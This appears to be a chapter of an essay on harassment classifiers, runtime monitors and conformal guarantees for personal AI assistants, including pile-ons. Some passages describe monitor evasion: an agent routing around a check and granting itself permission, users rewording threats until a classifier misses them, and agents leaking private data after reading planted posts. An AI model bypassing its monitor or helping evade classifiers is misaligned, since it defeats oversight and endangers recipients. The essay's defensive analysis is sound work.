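A harassment label records what an annotator thought when reading a text. The annotator is rarely the recipient and usually doesn't know her. Ghosh and colleagues told their twelve annotators to consider the speaker's intent and whether the text made them uncomfortable. The annotators all lived in the United States, and most had a background in creative writing. They agreed with one another about 74 per cent of the time.

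Majority voting hides disagreement among annotators. If two annotators call a message harassment and a third doesn't, the dataset records it as harassment. A classifier that gives the same answer is scored as correct, even though one of the three annotators disagreed.

In 2021 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues estimated how much testing classifiers against majority judgements overstates their performance. They first tried to remove disagreement due to carelessness, where the same person would answer differently on another day. They then compared the classifiers with the remaining judgements of individual people. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the score of a classifier of toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

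Annotators' disagreements also correlate with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked Americans to rate posts for toxicity and answer questions about their beliefs. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic.

One view is that developers should treat disagreement as noise. Annotators get tired, misread sarcasm and click the wrong button, and averaging several answers removes most such errors. A company also needs a single label for each message so that it can treat the same message consistently. Courts similarly apply a single standard when they ask what a hypothetical reasonable person would think.

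The opposing view is that developers can learn from annotators' disagreement whose standard a label reflects. Suppose 100 people label a message that insults a minority. Of the 20 who belong to that minority, 18 call it harassment, as do 16 of the other 80. That makes 34 of 100, so by majority vote the dataset records the message as harmless. Adding annotators from the same population would only make the developer more confident in that label.

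Each view is right about a different kind of disagreement, and Gordon's method suggests a way to tell the two kinds apart. Averaging is sensible when a person changes her own answer on being asked again, but when two groups each repeat their earlier answers, it just picks the larger group's answer.

Chance and Chang provide newer evidence that the choice of annotators matters. They compared the models with annotators from the groups that the slurs insult, using a measure that gives 0 for random agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the 300 posts, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur aimed at Black people, almost every model scored below zero. A program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 per cent of the time. Only two of the models did better, and only with the extra definitions.

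Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers choose the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men with certain backgrounds, and that software predict how those people would vote. When moderators of online communities composed such juries, the verdict changed for 14 per cent of comments. Somebody still has to choose the standard, but this method makes the choice visible.

For unwanted letters, the best jury is often the recipient alone, although that would let the councillor block the reporter's questions.

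### One harassing message in a thousand

Even a classifier trained on excellent labels has trouble when its target is rare. Suppose personal AIs send a million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are harassing. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the harassing messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

- It flags 950 of the 1,000 harassing messages.
- It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

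Of the 10,940 flags, 950 are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if π is the share of messages that are harassing, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless messages it flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A benchmark can hide this. This classifier would have an F1 of 97 per cent on a test with equal numbers of harassing and harmless messages, but its F1 on the million messages is 16 per cent. *FlexGuard*'s benchmark is half benign, and about half of the samples that people labelled for Aegis 2.0 are unsafe. Developers have good reason to balance their data, since a random sample of 4,000 messages would contain about four harassing ones. But balancing means that an assistant's developer can't tell from a published F1 how many flags will be right.

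The 0.1 per cent figure is an assumption. For comparison, the word list used in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) flagged 0.086 per cent of users' messages to AI systems in what appears to be its insult category, and 0.023 per cent in its threat category. People may write differently to a machine than to a former partner, and a word list misses politely worded threats. Still, it would be surprising if most messages from personal AIs were harassing.

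A developer can raise the score at which the classifier flags a message. The second row of the table below is the example above. The other rows use invented numbers, but every useful classifier has a similar trade-off.

| Threshold | Harassing messages caught | Harassing messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
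| Medium | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Very high | 600 | 400 | 100 | 86% |

At the highest threshold most flags are right, but 400 harassing messages get through. These are probably mostly the carefully worded ones, because explicit threats tend to get the highest scores. A stalker who knows that an assistant is checking his letters has a reason to word them carefully.

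A precision of 9 per cent doesn't by itself make blocking wrong. At the medium threshold, the classifier blocks about 10.5 harmless messages for each harassing one, so the harms on each side have to be weighed, as with address requests. Delivering a death threat is clearly more than 10.5 times as bad as blocking a birthday greeting. But an insult is less harmful than a death threat, and some of the blocked messages would be job applications or questions to a doctor. Someone who sends 30 messages a day through an assistant would have about nine harmless ones blocked every month, and would probably switch to an assistant without the classifier.

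The assistant could respond to a flag by asking the user to reread the message before sending it, so a false alarm would cause little inconvenience. This also helps users who write in anger and would later regret it, but a determined stalker will send the message anyway.

Another option is to check flagged messages with a second model. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower reasoning model should examine. Suppose the second model keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags among the 10,940 messages and removes 95 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 63 per cent are right. This calculation assumes that the second model can detect the first one's mistakes, but the two will share many mistakes if they were trained on similar labels.

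The best remedy is probably to use the classifier where harassment is common. If the assistant runs it only on messages to people who have asked the user to stop or have reported him, perhaps 10 per cent of those messages are harassing. With the same error rates, 91 per cent of the flags would be right. The error rates would likely be somewhat worse, because an angry but legitimate message about who collects the children looks more like harassment than a note to a colleague does. Messages to a woman who has been too afraid to complain would also go unchecked.

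### Messages that classifiers get wrong

Error rates are averages over a collection of messages. Several kinds of message that are common in stalking are much harder to classify than average.

A classifier that scores one message at a time can't recognise harassment that builds up over many messages. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) found that the surrounding conversation was critical for identifying harassment in private messages, and that a series of language-model checks could outperform toxicity classifiers trained mainly on public posts. A developer should therefore give the classifier the whole conversation, not just the latest message. Adding up the scores of separate messages is a poor substitute, because a polite stalker's messages may score no higher than those of an affectionate nephew.

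Coded insults are also difficult to classify because outsiders may not understand them. In 2016 antisemitic internet users put three pairs of brackets around the names of people they thought were Jewish. Once outsiders understood the code, developers could add examples to their training data. But two people who have lived together can have codes that no outsider will ever learn. If a man used to hit his girlfriend whenever she mentioned Blackpool, a postcard of Blackpool may frighten her more than an explicit threat. No public dataset contains that example, and his assistant will learn the code only if one of them explains it.

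Dialect causes false alarms. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The datasets' own labels had the same bias, and annotators who knew a tweet's dialect were less likely to call it offensive. The problem hasn't gone away, since all the systems Chance and Chang audited did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post in the set as harmful. A personal AI with such a classifier would interrupt some users' ordinary conversations with friends much more often than other people's.

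Victims often have to repeat what their abusers wrote. A woman may ask her AI assistant to send her solicitor a list of messages she has received, including "I know where you sleep". The Aegis 2.0 policy allows an AI to explain what a threat is, but its threat category has no exception for quoting one as evidence. An annotator who applied the policy literally would mark her list as unsafe, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn to block it. Exempting text in quotation marks wouldn't work, because a stalker could put his own threats in them.

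The assistant can handle many of these cases by checking its records before it runs the classifier. If the quoted words appear in a message the woman received, and she is sending them to someone other than their author, the assistant can let them through. It can check both conditions in a log. A threat made by telephone would fail the first condition, and her message would then pass only if the classifier recognized it as a report.

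## What a proof is worth when one of its terms is a classifier

A developer can put a classifier's label directly into a safety specification. Let s(m) be the score that the classifier gives a message m, and t the threshold at which it calls a message harassing. The rule "never send a message that the classifier labels harassing" is then, at every event in the trace,

if Send(m), then s(m) < t.

This is a level 4 specification in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, a logical formula that contains a learned predicate. An engineer can prove that it holds for every possible message without examining the classifier. As with the password rule, the engineer checks a small monitor, which here sends a message only if s(m) is below t.

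For that reason, the proof would hold for any classifier, including one that scored messages at random or gave every message a zero, so it doesn't show whether this one recognises harassment. If the classifier always returned zero, the assistant could send a death threat every hour without violating the specification.

### Obeying the label, getting it right and preventing harassment

A company that advertises an assistant that "provably never sends harassing messages" could be making any of three claims.

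| Claim | Evidence for it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor obeys the label | A proof | A route to the network that bypasses the monitor |
| The label is usually right | Error rates on labelled messages | New users, new kinds of message, bad labels |
| No harassment occurs | What recipients report afterwards | Anything that torments the target, including acts that involve no message |

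In practice, a system can fail even to obey the classifier's label. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tried to get around their own monitor, which was supposed to keep casualty records off certain computers. The rules were correct, but gaps in the software around them let three tools put a record on a forbidden computer without passing the check, and let the agent issue itself the permission that one rule required.

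Even a perfectly accurate classifier wouldn't prevent all harassment. A stalker's monthly flowers contain no harassing text, and he can type his threats on his own phone. Retraining the classifier doesn't invalidate the proof, but somebody has to measure the error rates again.

### Conformal risk control

Statisticians can offer more than a benchmark score as evidence that the label is usually right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a procedure that sets a classifier's threshold so that its expected error stays below a chosen level α. For a harassment monitor it works like this:

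1. Collect n harassing messages that the classifier did not see in training. This is the calibration set.
2. Let λ be the monitor's strictness. It blocks a message if s(m) ≥ 1 − λ, so at λ = 1 it blocks everything.
3. Let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if message i gets through at strictness λ, and 0 if the monitor blocks it. Let R(λ) be the average of these losses, which is the share of the calibration set that gets through.
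4. Use the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The procedure guarantees that the next harassing message gets through with probability at most α. With 999 calibration messages and α = 5 per cent, the formula allows up to 49 misses, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05. With fewer than 19 messages, even zero misses cannot meet the 5 per cent limit, so the procedure blocks everything.

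To see why it works, imagine setting the threshold with all 1,000 messages in hand, including the next one, so that at most 50 get through. If the next message is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being among those 50 is at most 5 per cent. The developer hasn't seen it yet, so the formula counts it as a miss in advance, which makes the real threshold at least as strict as the imaginary one. The argument also needs the loss never to rise as the monitor gets stricter. That is true of missed messages, but not of a loss that also counts harmless messages blocked by mistake. (*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to losses of that sort when the procedure is stable enough.)

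*Exchangeability* is the assumption that the next case could equally well have been any of the calibration cases. When it holds, the method is very accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10 per cent limit on the share of each tumour that an image classifier could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the same images, the classifier missed 9.87 per cent on average.

Many commercial models return only "block" or "allow", so a developer has no threshold to adjust. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, vary the model's written instructions instead. They keep only the sets of instructions whose miss rate is below a target with 90 per cent confidence, then choose the set that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. They tested this on attempts to hijack or extract information from AI systems, not on harassment. In one test with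 a target of 10 per cent, GPT-5.4 mini missed 1 per cent of attacks and blocked 22 per cent of harmless inputs. With a target of 30 per cent, it missed 18 per cent and blocked 11 per cent.

### What the percentage counts

A guarantee of "at most 1 per cent" can be worthless if it is a percentage of the wrong thing. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone, and limits the share of *all* the agent's actions that are harmful. That makes sense when harmful actions are fairly common. But if one message in a thousand is harassing, as in the earlier example, an assistant with no classifier has a rate of 0.1 per cent and meets a 1 per cent limit. The useful figure for someone being harassed is the share of harassing messages that get through.

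Even that figure is an average over different kinds of harassment. If nine in ten harassing messages in the calibration set are crude threats and the rest are polite letters, a classifier could miss about 1 per cent of the threats and 40 per cent of the letters, and still miss only 5 per cent overall. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that make payments, where an acceptable average can hide frequent errors in the one field that matters, such as the recipient's account. It proposes a separate threshold and risk limit for each kind of field. A developer could do the same for each kind of harassment, but would need enough examples of each, and stalkers' polite letters are hard to collect.

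### A campaign of twenty messages

A 5 per cent miss rate also leaves open what happens to someone who receives many messages. Take a man who sends 20 harassing messages through his assistant. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is

0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶,

which is zero for practical purposes. If the errors are fully correlated, so that the classifier misses either all of his messages or none, the chance is 5 per cent. The middle row of the table assumes that the classifier always misses 4 per cent of senders, perhaps because of how they write, and misses about 1 per cent of everybody else's messages.

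| Errors | All 20 get through | At least one gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10²⁶ | 64% | 1 |
| Partly correlated | 4% | 22% | 1 |
| Fully correlated | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The miss rate is 5 per cent in every row, so a conformal guarantee of 5 per cent can't distinguish them. Which row is worst depends on the harm. If a single threat is enough to cause the harm, independent errors are worst, because at least one threat will probably reach her. If the harm comes from months of unbroken contact, correlated errors are far worse.

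Real errors are probably closer to the lower rows. A man tends to write all his letters in the same style, so a classifier that labels the first one friendly will probably label the ninth friendly too. A company that multiplied its miss rate by itself 20 times would therefore be badly wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about backup components, whose failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Two classifiers that each miss 5 per cent of harassing messages together miss 0.25 per cent if their errors are unrelated, and 5 per cent if they make the same mistakes.

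### Users who write for the classifier

So far the man hasn't reacted to the monitor, but if it blocks a threat, he can tell his assistant to reword it and try again. If each version has a 5 per cent chance of getting through and the errors are independent, 14 versions give him slightly better than even odds of getting at least one through, and 45 give him a 90 per cent chance. The monitor still acts on the classifier's label every time, and the classifier still misses only 5 per cent of a random sample of harassing messages. The messages he gets through aren't a random sample, because he can keep rewording a threat until the classifier misses it.

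Jawad and colleagues measured this effect by letting an attacker try many variants of each attack. One set of instructions, which another method had optimised for average performance, missed 37 per cent of attacks on the first try and 80 per cent when the attacker had 40 tries. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been nearly 100 per cent, so some attacks failed however often the attacker varied them. The strictest certified instructions missed at most 7 per cent, even after 100 tries. Jawad and colleagues call this a test result and not part of the guarantee, which doesn't cover attackers who adapt. They add that a change in the users or in the mix of attacks can also invalidate the guarantee.

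Statisticians can bound how much a guarantee weakens when future cases differ from past ones. Let d be the total variation distance between the calibration messages and the new ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a bound that here means

miss rate ≤ α + d.

With α = 5 per cent and d = 0.3, the classifier may miss up to 35 per cent. If the man writes only messages unlike anything in the calibration set, d is 1 and the bound rises to 105 per cent, so it no longer limits how often he gets through. Estimating d is also usually impractical, because it requires knowing how likely every possible message is before and after the change.

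Partial remedies exist for milder changes. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that a developer can reduce the loss by giving less weight to calibration data that differ more from current cases, which suits slow changes in slang. Angelopoulos and colleagues also address an adversary who can make any change on a fixed list, such as swapping two letters. The developer counts a calibration message as missed if any listed variant of it gets through. This doesn't account for changes outside the list, which a stalker could make with a language model.

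Rewording prompts can make a classifier much less accurate. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a small model was trained on ordinary prompts to sort requests into 14 categories. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time on new ordinary prompts, but 59.1 per cent of the time on prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard.

A search for messages with low classifier scores finds some that really are gentler and others that the classifier misjudges, which is an example of Goodhart's law. "I know where you sleep" might become "Hope the new flat is quiet at night." A classifier would probably pass that sentence, but a woman who told nobody she had moved would learn from it that the sender had found her. A search that uses a better language model finds such sentences faster.

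Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise. An assistant that only needs a score below t can stop there, which is safer than rewarding it for the lowest score possible. The assistant then has no incentive to keep searching for lower-scoring wordings, but a user whose message is blocked still has one. Limiting how often he may rewrite the message would help more, and a monitor can count his attempts, although he can still test wordings on another assistant that uses a similar classifier.

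### Monitors that can answer "unknown"

The monitor described so far treats a score just below the threshold like a score of zero. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues built one that distinguishes definite verdicts from presumptive ones. It combines checks on location, on timing and order, and on text. Each check returns satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated, and the worst of these verdicts becomes the overall result. A text check can return a definite verdict only if it relies on an official marking rather than on wording.

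In one of their simulations, an aircraft flies under the protective medical marking. Its manifest lists "cargo", but a description further down mentions ammunition. Flying across the front line is lawful, and so is carrying ammunition, but doing both under that marking isn't. The monitor can refuse the crossing only by combining the route, the earlier grant of the marking and the manifest's text.

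On nine simulated attacks, the text check alone stopped two. All three checks together stopped eight and referred the ninth, a presumptive case, to a human operator. When the monitor was set to block presumptive violations too, it stopped all nine. It refused none of the nine harmless runs in either setting. The researchers designed the attacks themselves, and their text check was only a list of cue words, which they admit a paraphrase would defeat. They suggest replacing the list with a classifier whose error rate has a conformal guarantee.

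For a personal AI, a click on a link that ends contact would be a definite request to stop, while a classifier's reading of "I need some space this month" would be presumptive. An evacuation team has an officer who can settle doubtful cases, but a personal AI usually has only its user. If the monitor asked the man whether she meant stop, he would say no. The monitor should therefore block the message or send the question to a reviewer, who would have to see her reply. In this case it could also wait a month, since she is asking for at least that on either reading.

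Some uncertainty resolves with time. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that leaves a verdict open while a required response could still arrive in time. Once the deadline passes, the verdict is yes or no. But uncertainty about what a sentence means can last indefinitely, as can an unanswered question in a residual policy.

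The formal part of such a monitor is still useful. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) finds that language models acting as judges struggle with patterns that extend over time, and recommends formal monitoring tools for those patterns. TemporalGuard, described in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), divides the work by turning each message in a conversation into basic true-or-false statements and then checking past-time rules over them. The rule against writing after a request to stop could be checked the same way, with a model judging whether each reply asks the sender to stop and verified code recording the result.

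### The dispute over proofs about the real world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of provable safety, argues that nobody should expect strong formal guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and in his view physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof about a physical system applies only to an approximation of it.

Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have built reliable models on them. He also points out that people can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. His immediate aim is infrastructure that provably can't be broken by a specified class of adversaries, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. He expects AI to make such proofs easy to produce.

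His point about physics doesn't help with harassment, because even someone who could simulate every atom of a letter and its reader would have to decide which of the reader's reactions show that the letter was harassment. His point about infrastructure does help, because a monitor on an assistant's only route to the network is a small system that engineers can design with proof in mind. Other critics object that proving a program does what its owner wants is much easier than proving it damages nothing else, because the second proof requires a description of everything the program might damage. For a personal AI, that description would have to include each recipient's private history.

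David Manheim takes the middle position that proofs can make a system safe in a narrow domain. His example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for self-driving cars about distances, braking and right of way. An opaque AI can drive while a simple verified program blocks any action that breaks the rules. Manheim first wrote that such cars would "have" accidents only if their sensors failed. After a critic objected, he changed "have" to "cause", because a pedestrian can still run into the road. He accepts that the result is safety "modulo assumptions", including assumptions about how pedestrians behave. Sceptics doubt that the verified program can be strict enough to guarantee safety and still let the car drive well.

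Manheim's change of verb suggests that an AI company could honestly promise that its assistant obeys court orders and stops writing after a logged request, because it can prove both. It can't prove that nobody will be harassed. The comparison with driving is limited because harassment has no measurable event like a collision. Manheim also expects a verified gate to catch most messages hidden in an AI's output, because the gate should be able to decode whatever the receiving system can. That is plausible between machines, but it fails for the postcard of Blackpool, which only the woman can decode, from her own memories.

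Dalrymple and colleagues defend their world models by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit. This is the best argument for putting learned predicates under a logical top level. Each predicate has a name, a version, a threshold, a set of labels and a measured error rate, and an outsider can challenge any of them. If a threat reaches a woman, an investigator can use the log to find out whether the monitor malfunctioned, the classifier scored the message too low or nobody recorded her request that the sender stop. A company that only instructs its model not to harass people would have much more trouble finding the cause. Still, an explicit assumption can be false, and a long formal document may persuade people who never check it.

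Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that self-driving cars monitor their assumptions and switch to a backup mode when one fails. With users' consent, a developer could do something similar for a classifier by having staff check a random sample of the messages it passed. If the sample contained more harassment than the guarantee allows, the developer would make the classifier stricter. In the earlier example, one message in a thousand is harassing and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those, so staff would have to read about 20,000 private messages to find one that it missed.

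## Pile-ons in which every participant's AI keeps its rules

A receptionist at a veterinary surgery turns away a man with an injured dog because the surgery is closing. Someone films her, and the clip spreads with her name attached. The next day, 5,000 people each ask their AI to tell her what they think. Every assistant writes a civil message and obeys a rule that allows one message a day to any stranger. She receives 5,000 complaints, which would take her almost 42 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

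In a *pile-on*, many people direct messages at one target in a short time, with or without coordination. Suppose 5,000 people each use an AI assistant to send the same woman a polite criticism. A classifier that checks the messages one at a time has no basis for blocking any of them, because each is polite. If she asks for the messages to stop, each request binds only the assistant that receives it, so she would have to send 5,000 requests.

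### Why separate limits don't produce a total limit

Let xᵢ be the number of messages that assistant i sends her in a day, and suppose engineers have proved that xᵢ ≤ k for each of n assistants. Adding these up gives

x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ n·k.

Separate proofs that each of n assistants sends at most k messages only limit the total to nk, since every assistant may send k. They don't imply any fixed ceiling on the total, because B + 1 assistants that send one message each will exceed any ceiling B while keeping their own limits.

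If each assistant decides from its own trace alone, the only rule that caps the total number of messages for any number of users is one that never lets an assistant write to her. If a rule allows a message after even one trace, and 5,000 users have that trace, all 5,000 assistants may write. Making the rule random doesn't avoid this, because if each of n assistants sends its message with probability q > 0, the expected total is n·q, which grows without limit as n grows.

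A pile-on can happen even when every assistant keeps its rules, just as drivers who all obey the speed limit can still cause a traffic jam. The logic can express a limit on the total number of messages. The formula that capped one man's unanswered letters would work just as well on a combined log of every assistant's messages to the receptionist, but no monitor has that log.

To prove a ceiling, an engineer needs one of three further assumptions:

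- At most N assistants can write to her, which gives a ceiling of N·k.
- Every assistant consults and updates a shared count before it sends anything.
- Every message to her passes through a single gate that counts them.

An AI company could cap the total number of messages its users send to one person each day. But if ten companies each set the cap at 50, that person can still receive 500 messages a day.

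### Whether anyone is a harasser

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns up the current on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. In a second case, which Parfit called the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up the current by one step on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

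He thought they were obviously acting wrongly. He explained that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if nobody could notice its effect alone. In one version of this principle, the act is wrong only if the person also knows the facts and believes that enough others will do the same. Under that version, a man who knows that thousands of people are writing to the receptionist needs a good reason to join them, but a man who thinks he is the only one does not.

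Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denies that cases like Parfit's are possible. He would say that if the receptionist is calm before the first message and desperate after the last, at least one message must have made a difference that she could report. Nobody knows in advance which message that will be, so every sender risks sending it. Suppose the pile-on makes her take three months off work, about 500 hours, and each of the 5,000 messages is equally likely to be the one that triggers this. Each sender then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of making her lose 500 hours. That is an expected loss of six minutes, which is small but probably more than most senders gain by criticising a stranger.

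Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan, also in 2011, that there may be no such message. "Desperate" is a vague word, like "heap". Taking sand from a heap one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap, but that doesn't mean one particular grain made the difference. Similarly, a person can go from calm to desperate without any single message marking the change. If Nefsky is right, there is no decisive message, so Kagan can't calculate the chance of sending it.

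Her objection is persuasive for dread, which builds up gradually. It is weaker for events such as the receptionist's dismissal, which happen at a particular moment and could have a particular trigger. Pile-ons also differ from Parfit's machines in that each message has a small effect the receptionist can notice, since it takes time to read.

Kagan's calculation gives an awkward result for people who join late. If the target has already received 40,000 messages and left her job, another message is unlikely to trigger anything, so the calculation counts least against the people who could most easily have known what she was going through. Lawyers have tended to take the opposite view. *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), a report by the Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, records the Criminal Bar Association's argument that later senders may be more culpable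 because they had more opportunity to see the harm.

Someone who writes to the receptionist in order to add to the flood of messages can fairly be called a harasser, and arguably so can someone who knows about the flood and doesn't care, but not someone who has no idea that others are writing. A personal AI may be able to find out how many people have written even if its user hasn't looked.

### How pile-ons start among people

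Most people who join a pile-on may not think of it as harassment. For a 2021 study, the communication researcher Alice Marwick interviewed 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine who worked on safety at social media platforms. In the pattern she calls morally motivated networked harassment, a member of an online community accuses someone of breaking its moral norms. Other members are outraged and write to the target, partly to show that they share those norms. Her evidence about motives is indirect, because she interviewed targets and platform staff instead of senders. But if she is right, asking users whether they mean to harass anyone would identify very few of them.

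A small group can also imitate a crowd. Catherine Han and colleagues studied the "hate raids" of summer 2021 on Twitch, a live-streaming site, in which attackers filled streamers' chat windows with hateful messages, often with bots. The attackers disproportionately targeted streamers who identified as Black or LGBTQ+. A small group can do this without bots. The Alan Turing Institute told the Law Commission that if 50 people each post one message and reply to everyone else's, they produce about 2,500 messages (50 + 50 × 49) in a few minutes. A limit on each assistant works better against a small group than against 5,000 separate people, as long as one person can't run hundreds of accounts.

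### Why two governments have struggled to regulate pile-ons

British harassment law normally requires a course of conduct by one person, but it can also apply to an organiser. Under the 1997 Act, anyone who helps or encourages someone else's harassing act is treated as having done it themselves. The Law Commission illustrates the limits of this rule with an imaginary MP, Ruby, who calls for an end to the gender pay gap.

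- Oscar starts a forum thread urging people to abuse her, and sends her one abusive tweet himself. The tweets that his thread prompts count as part of his course of conduct, so he is probably guilty of harassment.
- Naomi never sees the thread. She notices the abuse and adds an obscene comment of her own. Her comment may be an offence by itself, but it isn't part of anyone's course of conduct.
- Mohammed knows about the abuse and sends Ruby a slightly patronising tweet with a link to his article on the pay gap. He adds to the flood too, but he is taking part in a political debate.

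Prosecutors seem to use the rule about organisers rarely, if ever. The Law Commission's *Reform of the criminal law needed to protect victims from online abuse* quotes an earlier finding that criminal law had little effect on some forms of group abuse. The Commission therefore considered a new offence of knowingly taking part in an uncoordinated pile-on.

Most of the organisations consulted about a pile-on offence had doubts. The Crown Prosecution Service expected it to be difficult to prove that a sender knew what other people had sent. The Alan Turing Institute thought it unfair to blame each sender for everyone else's actions. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech group, asked how many comments would make a pile-on, and the campaign group Sex Matters warned that powerful people would use the offence against their critics. Demos, a think tank, pointed out that messages in the same wave can mean opposite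 things. In 2020, for example, fans of Korean pop music filled a racist hashtag with support for anti-racist protesters.

The Commission decided against the offence and relied instead on a proposed general offence of sending messages likely to cause serious distress, with intent to cause harm and without a reasonable excuse. A court could have treated the pile-on as part of the context. Ministers later dropped this general offence from the bill that became the Online Safety Act 2023. It would hardly have helped the receptionist anyway, because most of the people who wrote to her didn't intend to harm her.

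Australia's Online Safety Act has a flaw similar to that of rules applied to each AI separately. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Act 2021 Review issues paper* (2024) explains that the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, must assess each abusive post against the legal threshold separately. A post's being part of a "volumetric attack", the Australian term for a pile-on, can be relevant, but a thousand posts that each fall just below the threshold may all stay up.

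Rickard (2024), in *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, quotes Nyadol Nyuon, a lawyer whom racist abusers followed across every social media platform she used. She took three months off work, largely because of the abuse. The eSafety Commissioner called it a volumetric attack. The government expects platforms to work together to detect such attacks, but Rickard found no examples of them doing so. Rickard recommended that the Act define a volumetric attack and that the regulator be able to send notices to several platforms after a single complaint.

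In the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026), ministers "note" these recommendations, meaning they need more analysis before taking a position. They say a definition would need careful testing if it is to last. Responding to a related proposal on online hate, they also call cumulative harm an "inherently subjective concept". Harm is subjective, but the volume of messages is much less so, because software can count it. Rickard wants a definition that covers both a large crowd and one person with many bots, which a count of messages would do and a count of senders would not. The definition would also have to require that the messages be about the same thing, so that it doesn't cover the ordinary messages a busy shop receives in a day.

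### Whether AI agents copy one another

Assistants that can see what other assistants have written may also imitate them. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, studied this with private information. They simulated Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that attracted more than two million of them within weeks in early 2026. In the simulation, 2,533 agents running on three GPT-5 models talked to one another for 25 simulated days. Each agent knew an invented user's private details.

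An agent's reply in a thread leaked private details 12.8 per cent of the time when the previous reply had leaked some, and 1.6 per cent of the time when it had not. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that leaking is contagious, because seeing another agent disclose something changes what an agent treats as acceptable.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because some communities on the site invited more disclosure than others. Leak rates ranged from under 2 per cent in technical communities to over 16 per cent in the one for introductions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tenth of all replies are in chatty threads, where 14 per cent leak, and the rest are in threads where 0.5 per cent do. Even if no agent influenced another, 10.7 per cent of the replies that follow a leak would leak, compared with 1.7 per cent of the others. Differences between threads could therefore account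 for most of the effect. To test whether agents influence one another, researchers could insert leaks into randomly chosen threads and compare the next replies with those in similar threads without an inserted leak.

Priyanshu and colleagues also placed single agents in frozen copies of the site, most of which contained planted posts that made sharing private details look normal. An instruction not to disclose anything cut the number of GPT-5 messages that leaked information from 2,296 to 482, but for GPT-4o the number fell only from 2,624 to 2,102. In the earlier research they review, agents on the real Moltbook adapted very little to one another, but language models in laboratory experiments formed shared conventions, which a committed minority could change.

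An assistant that reads a page of angry comments before drafting a message could plausibly write an angrier one, though none of this research is about complaints.

### Limits at the inbox and on platforms

The remedies for pile-ons differ mainly in where the counting happens. In the table, B is the ceiling that somebody has chosen.

| Remedy | What an engineer could prove | Who must cooperate | Cost to petitions, complaints and criticism |
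|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at the recipient's inbox | At most B messages a day from strangers reach her through that inbox | Her mail provider | A politician could set B to zero |
| Platform brake | At most B notifications an hour reach her from that platform | The platform | It may slow a protest as much as an attack |
| Shared allowance | Strangers' assistants send her at most B messages a day between them | AI companies and her mail provider | The first B people use up the allowance |
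| Check for flooding | Assistants stop soon after the published count reaches B | AI companies and whoever publishes the count | A company could falsely report that complaints have flooded it |
| Tracing | A particular account's AI read a particular code | The AI company and an authorised investigator | Critics may lose their anonymity |

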